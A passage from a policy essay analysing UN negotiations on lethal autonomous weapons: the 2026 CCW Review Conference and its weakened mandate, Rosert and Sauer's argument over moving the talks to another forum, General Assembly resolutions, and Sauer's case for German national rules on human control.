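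The report barely sets out a control scheme. It includes limits on targets, duration and area, the factors Sauer would vary with the context, but gives no levels of supervision for different situations. Panama regretted that the report lacked guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice and left out ethical considerations. Sauer had also criticised the 2019 principles for leaving out ethical considerations. India saw the elements as building on those principles and making them concrete, which is accurate but incomplete.

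States disagree about whether the two-tier approach survived. France said that the report confirmed it. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC found that the group had been unable to agree on the substance of prohibitions or restrictions and had only affirmed general principles of humanitarian law. The ban on unpredictable weapons had been dropped despite wide support, and the ban on targeting people also remained unresolved. The ICRC's assessment is more informative because a prohibition that repeats existing law rules out no additional weapons. France could fairly answer that negotiators now have a structure to fill in.

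### What the Review Conference decided in November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. The United States had submitted a paper in favour of a non-binding instrument, which states could apply at once, without ratification, and revise as technology changed. It argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a protocol within a year and settle the open questions during the negotiations. Løvold reports that early in the week a clear majority supported a third proposal, for a protocol by 2028.

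| | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | New protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal with majority support | New protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision of the conference | Instrument of open legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, and the parties never adopted one. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the majority's proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. Its supporters gave up on a protocol and proposed an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, then one of unspecified status. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions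 and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

Løvold's account of these closed sessions depends partly on what delegates said in the corridors, and the official final document does not name the objecting states. But Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) also identified Russia as an objector on the Friday. The United States opposed a binding result, as its own paper shows, and Løvold says it helped Russia weaken the text, but he attributes the final objections to Russia alone.

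Under the new mandate, the group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. It will examine how existing humanitarian law applies to LAWS, which measures would help states implement that law, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its report to the parties' 2028 meeting, the group must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The parties also endorsed the September elements. The group's next session begins on 1 March 2027.

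Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News, though she acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty. The campaign called the mandate "watered-down". There has been some progress, since the group may now write a whole instrument and must address its legal status by a fixed date. However, the word "elaborate" is not an advance, because the parties had already asked the group to "elaborate" measures in December 2021. Rosert and Sauer's 2020 verdict still applies to the point they would care about most, because the group has no instruction to prepare binding law and any one state can prevent it from recommending a protocol in 2028.

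Sauer's forecast has held up so far. The principles and the elements are both soft law, and the elements resemble the catalogue of best practices he had in mind. The talks did not break down, although the conference's failure to agree on its own agenda came close to that. Russia's stated position and the consensus rule made the forecast fairly safe in 2021, but it was still more accurate than the German government's view that the parties had already adopted a regulation.

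## Whether the work should move to another forum

Governments that want a treaty could stop waiting for the CCW and negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with landmines and cluster munitions. In his articles from 2016 to 2021, Sauer treated this as a fallback. He became more cautious about it during those years, while campaigners became more impatient.

### His position from 2016 to 2021

In October 2016, Sauer suggested that like-minded states could pursue a ban by other means. He thought a treaty might come about indirectly, because a taboo against machines deciding to kill was already forming and governments could turn it into law later, even if the technology had outpaced the talks by then.

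By spring 2020 the campaign was publicly considering a process outside the CCW. That May, Elvira Rosert and Sauer thought the conditions for such a "venue shift" did not exist yet. They preferred "venue reform", meaning changes to how the CCW itself makes decisions. In February 2021 Sauer was less definite. He wrote that it was too early to tell whether other forums could or should take over, or which ones, especially as the pandemic had upset meeting schedules everywhere.

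In September 2021 Sauer predicted that calls for moving to another forum would "most certainly increase" if the Review Conference that December brought no tangible results. The CCW would then have served as "only an incubator" once again, as it had for the treaties on mines and cluster munitions.

The conference agreed on little more than another mandate, and calls to move the work did increase. A July 2022 paper by Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues was subtitled "Time to Consider Alternative Formats". That November, Human Rights Watch made a fuller case for leaving. It wanted a process with a common purpose, decisions by vote, clear deadlines and open participation, which states could run independently or through the UN General Assembly. Minor's *Laws for LAWS* (2023) recommended the same two routes and called for clear legal standards for states willing to take part.

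### The comparison with lasers and landmines

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), Rosert and Sauer asked how states could create a binding rule on autonomous weapons and looked for answers in two earlier bans. They compared how campaigners described each weapon, which allies they won and which institution they worked through.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
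|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | Machines cannot tell civilians from combatants |
| Legal basis | Ban on unnecessary suffering | Duty to distinguish civilians from combatants | Human control, not yet a binding principle |
| Leading states | Sweden and France | Canada | None |
| Forum | CCW | Ottawa Process, outside the UN | CCW |
| Decisions | Consensus | Two-thirds majority if consensus failed | Consensus |

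The laser ban began with two governments, Sweden and Switzerland, which took it up in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC convened four meetings of technical, medical, psychological and legal experts. This quiet persuasion moved the United States from opposing a ban to leading the effort. By the time the CCW parties negotiated in 1995, most of the disagreement was about scope, and the United States got the narrower version it wanted, which covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.

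In the Ottawa negotiations on mines, which Canada launched in 1996, only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the text. The others finished the treaty in fourteen months.

Rosert and Sauer thought that the campaign against autonomous weapons was copying the mine campaign too closely. Mines and lasers cause characteristic injuries, which campaigners could show in photographs or ask people to imagine, but autonomous weapons do not. The claim that autonomous weapons cannot recognise civilians might also stop being true as technology improves. They therefore advised the campaign to base its case on human dignity and a duty of human control instead, and Sauer repeated this advice in 2021.

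They objected to leaving the CCW because the campaign still had too few allies among governments. They had no complaint about how it recruited allies and spread expertise.

### Whether the conditions for a shift now exist

According to the article, for a shift to succeed, about a third of all states should support the cause, influential governments should be among them, and one "champion state" should take the lead.

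In 2020 Rosert and Sauer counted thirty supporters, less than half of the about 64 states that make up a third of the UN's 193 members. They mistakenly described all thirty as CCW parties. Sauer corrected this in February 2021, when he wrote that twenty-six of some thirty countries were CCW parties.

The threshold of 64 states is open to doubt. Rosert and Sauer took it from a theory of how norms spread, in which a third of all states is roughly the point where the rest begin to follow. That theory is weak evidence of how many governments are needed to start negotiating. By their own account, only 25 states supported the declaration on cluster munitions that Sweden presented at the CCW's Third Review Conference, yet Norway's invitation to Oslo still led to a treaty. Rosert and Sauer attribute this success to the European middle powers in the group and to its growing momentum. If they are right,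 who the supporters are matters more than whether there are 64 of them.

By late summer 2026, more than seventy states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva group's text. That is above 64, but it measures something different from the 2020 figure of thirty, which counted states calling for a treaty to ban the weapons. The states in the later count have said only that the text is good enough to start from, and some may want to negotiate only in the CCW. A better comparison with the 2020 figure is the number of states that support negotiating a legally binding instrument. Campaigners put it at more than 120, though those states have not said they would leave the CCW to get one.

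The other two conditions are also closer to being met. In 2020 Austria was the only EU member among the thirty, and supporters in the Global South had not managed to form a coalition with Western states. Austria's proposal for a protocol in November 2026 had both Western and Latin American co-sponsors. Austria is the obvious candidate for champion, though it was still seeking that protocol inside the CCW, whereas Canada and Norway had invited other governments to negotiate elsewhere. By the standards of the 2020 article, a shift no longer looks premature, but it still lacks a government willing to invite others to negotiate outside the CCW.

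### Majority voting inside the CCW

Rosert and Sauer proposed instead to keep the talks in the CCW and drop the consensus rule. They argued that consensus is the tradition in Geneva but the convention does not necessarily require it, so the parties could in theory decide by majority. They wanted the campaign to lobby for this. Success would bring a binding instrument and restore the CCW to its original purpose, which would also help with later weapons.

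They did not explain how a majority would get such a change past the states that benefit from the veto. The parties have since moved in the opposite direction, instructing the group to work by consensus in the mandates of 2021, 2023 and 2026. Those instructions apply only to the group, so the parties could still try to vote at one of their own meetings, for example when they receive its report in 2028. But they would face Russia's open resistance, and at the last Review Conference the majority that wanted a protocol weakened its own proposal rather than try to force a vote.

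The legal gain would also be small, since a protocol adopted over Russian and American objections would bind those two countries no more than a treaty negotiated elsewhere. Reform would let the experts carry on with their text, and the objecting states might keep taking part. But more than sixty UN members have not joined the CCW and would have no vote. If Angela Kane was right that the veto was part of the forum's appeal, abolishing it might also drive out the governments whose presence is the main reason for staying in the CCW.

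Reforming the current forum is the least convincing of the article's recommendations. Supporters would have to defy the military powers about as much as they would by moving the talks elsewhere, and they would have to win a dispute over procedure before they could start on the treaty.

### The General Assembly

Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, unlike in the CCW. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution, adopted in December 2024 by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third in November 2025, by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, and 163 countries supported another in October 2026.

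Russia voted against the first three. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third, so American resistance to the subject now extends beyond Geneva.

None of the General Assembly's first three resolutions opened treaty negotiations. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly called on the Geneva group to complete its elements for an instrument, as the Austrian ambassador Kmentt noted in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* (2026). The Assembly has so far pressed the CCW without trying to replace it, so a government that votes for such a resolution has not agreed to move the negotiations to New York.

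Kmentt argues that involving the Assembly can "democratize" the discussion. Many countries have not joined the CCW or cannot afford to follow its meetings, yet all of them will face the consequences of weapons that only a few are developing. He expects these weapons to be fairly cheap and to spread easily. A majority in the Assembly could also set a date for finishing a treaty, which no single state could veto.

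The same majority rule is also the first argument against a move, because states that lose a vote can ignore the result. States that want delay could answer every proposal in one forum by pointing to the other. The Geneva group has also spent years on legal and military detail, and diplomats in New York would have to learn it or bring in people who know it. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, acknowledges that many people expect faster progress in other forums, but warns that spreading the debate involves several trade-offs.

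Negotiators in New York could address the detail by starting from the elements the group adopted in September 2026. Losing the major military powers would be harder to remedy.

### A treaty without the major military powers

Supporters of a move accept that these powers would probably stay out. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, recommends a process like the one that began in Oslo. It concedes that the treaty "will not immediately bind the largest military powers" but expects the standards to spread. The ban on cluster munitions has 111 members, and using the weapons now damages a country's reputation.

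Rosert and Sauer described a similar effect for landmines. They credited the Ottawa Treaty with almost completely halting the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines, and cited research that it leads even states outside it to comply. That success looks less secure now than it did in 2020, because Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty out of fear of Russia.

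Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise in any case, for reasons Rosert and Sauer themselves gave. A mine victim's injuries show what kind of weapon was used, but after a drone strike outsiders may be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose the target. A government that can deny having used an autonomous weapon risks less damage to its reputation. This problem is a better argument against copying Ottawa than the number of supporters, because more signatures would not solve it.

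The value of such a treaty depends on which danger it is meant to reduce. It could keep a hundred or more governments from buying weapons that target people, and it might make exporters more careful. Sauer has reason to value both effects, since he has worried since 2016 about the technology spreading to extremist groups. The treaty would do much less to stop two great powers' systems from escalating a crisis at machine speed, which he also fears and which only the great powers can prevent.

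### What Sauer has written since 2021

Sauer's *List of Publications* includes five pieces from 2022 whose titles mention autonomy in weapons. One is *Autonomy in Weapons Systems and the Struggle for Regulation*, an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Another, written with Vanessa Vohs, called for a German national directive. None of his titles since then mentions the UN talks.

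In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen* (2023), a chapter for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, he argued that national rules should come first. Waiting for an international decision, he wrote, had become *müßig*, or pointless. He had already stopped expecting consensus in Geneva before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and he thought it more than unlikely that the UN would soon agree on guardrails that the Security Council's permanent members would also support. He concluded that Germany should regulate its own forces first and then argue credibly for an agreement abroad.

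The German rules he proposed would require the Bundeswehr to keep effective human control over its weapons and to give up systems that cannot ensure this or that are aimed exclusively at people, for example by recognising faces, body heat or gait. He saw no military disadvantage, since Germany did not want autonomous anti-personnel weapons and could still use autonomy against military objects. In July 2026 he welcomed new rules in two articles, *Endlich!* ("Finally!"), written alone, and *Bye bye, human in the loop*, written with Vohs. The titles evidently refer to the German defence ministry's AI guidelines, which Security.Table's *BMVg AI Guidelines* described as moving away from "human-in-the-loop", the idea that a person must take part in each decision to attack. Dropping that phrase is consistent with his 2023 chapter, in which he warned against confusing human control with remote control.

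In his articles of 2020 and 2021 and the 2023 chapter, Sauer takes no clear position on moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, and his arguments give reasons both for and against it. In 2020 he and Rosert opposed taking the issue outside the UN, but the Assembly is part of the UN. In 2023 he called the CCW the forum that was "currently still" decisive, so he evidently did not regard its role as permanent. But he envisaged an agreement that the permanent members of the Security Council would also support, and a majority vote in the Assembly cannot secure their support.
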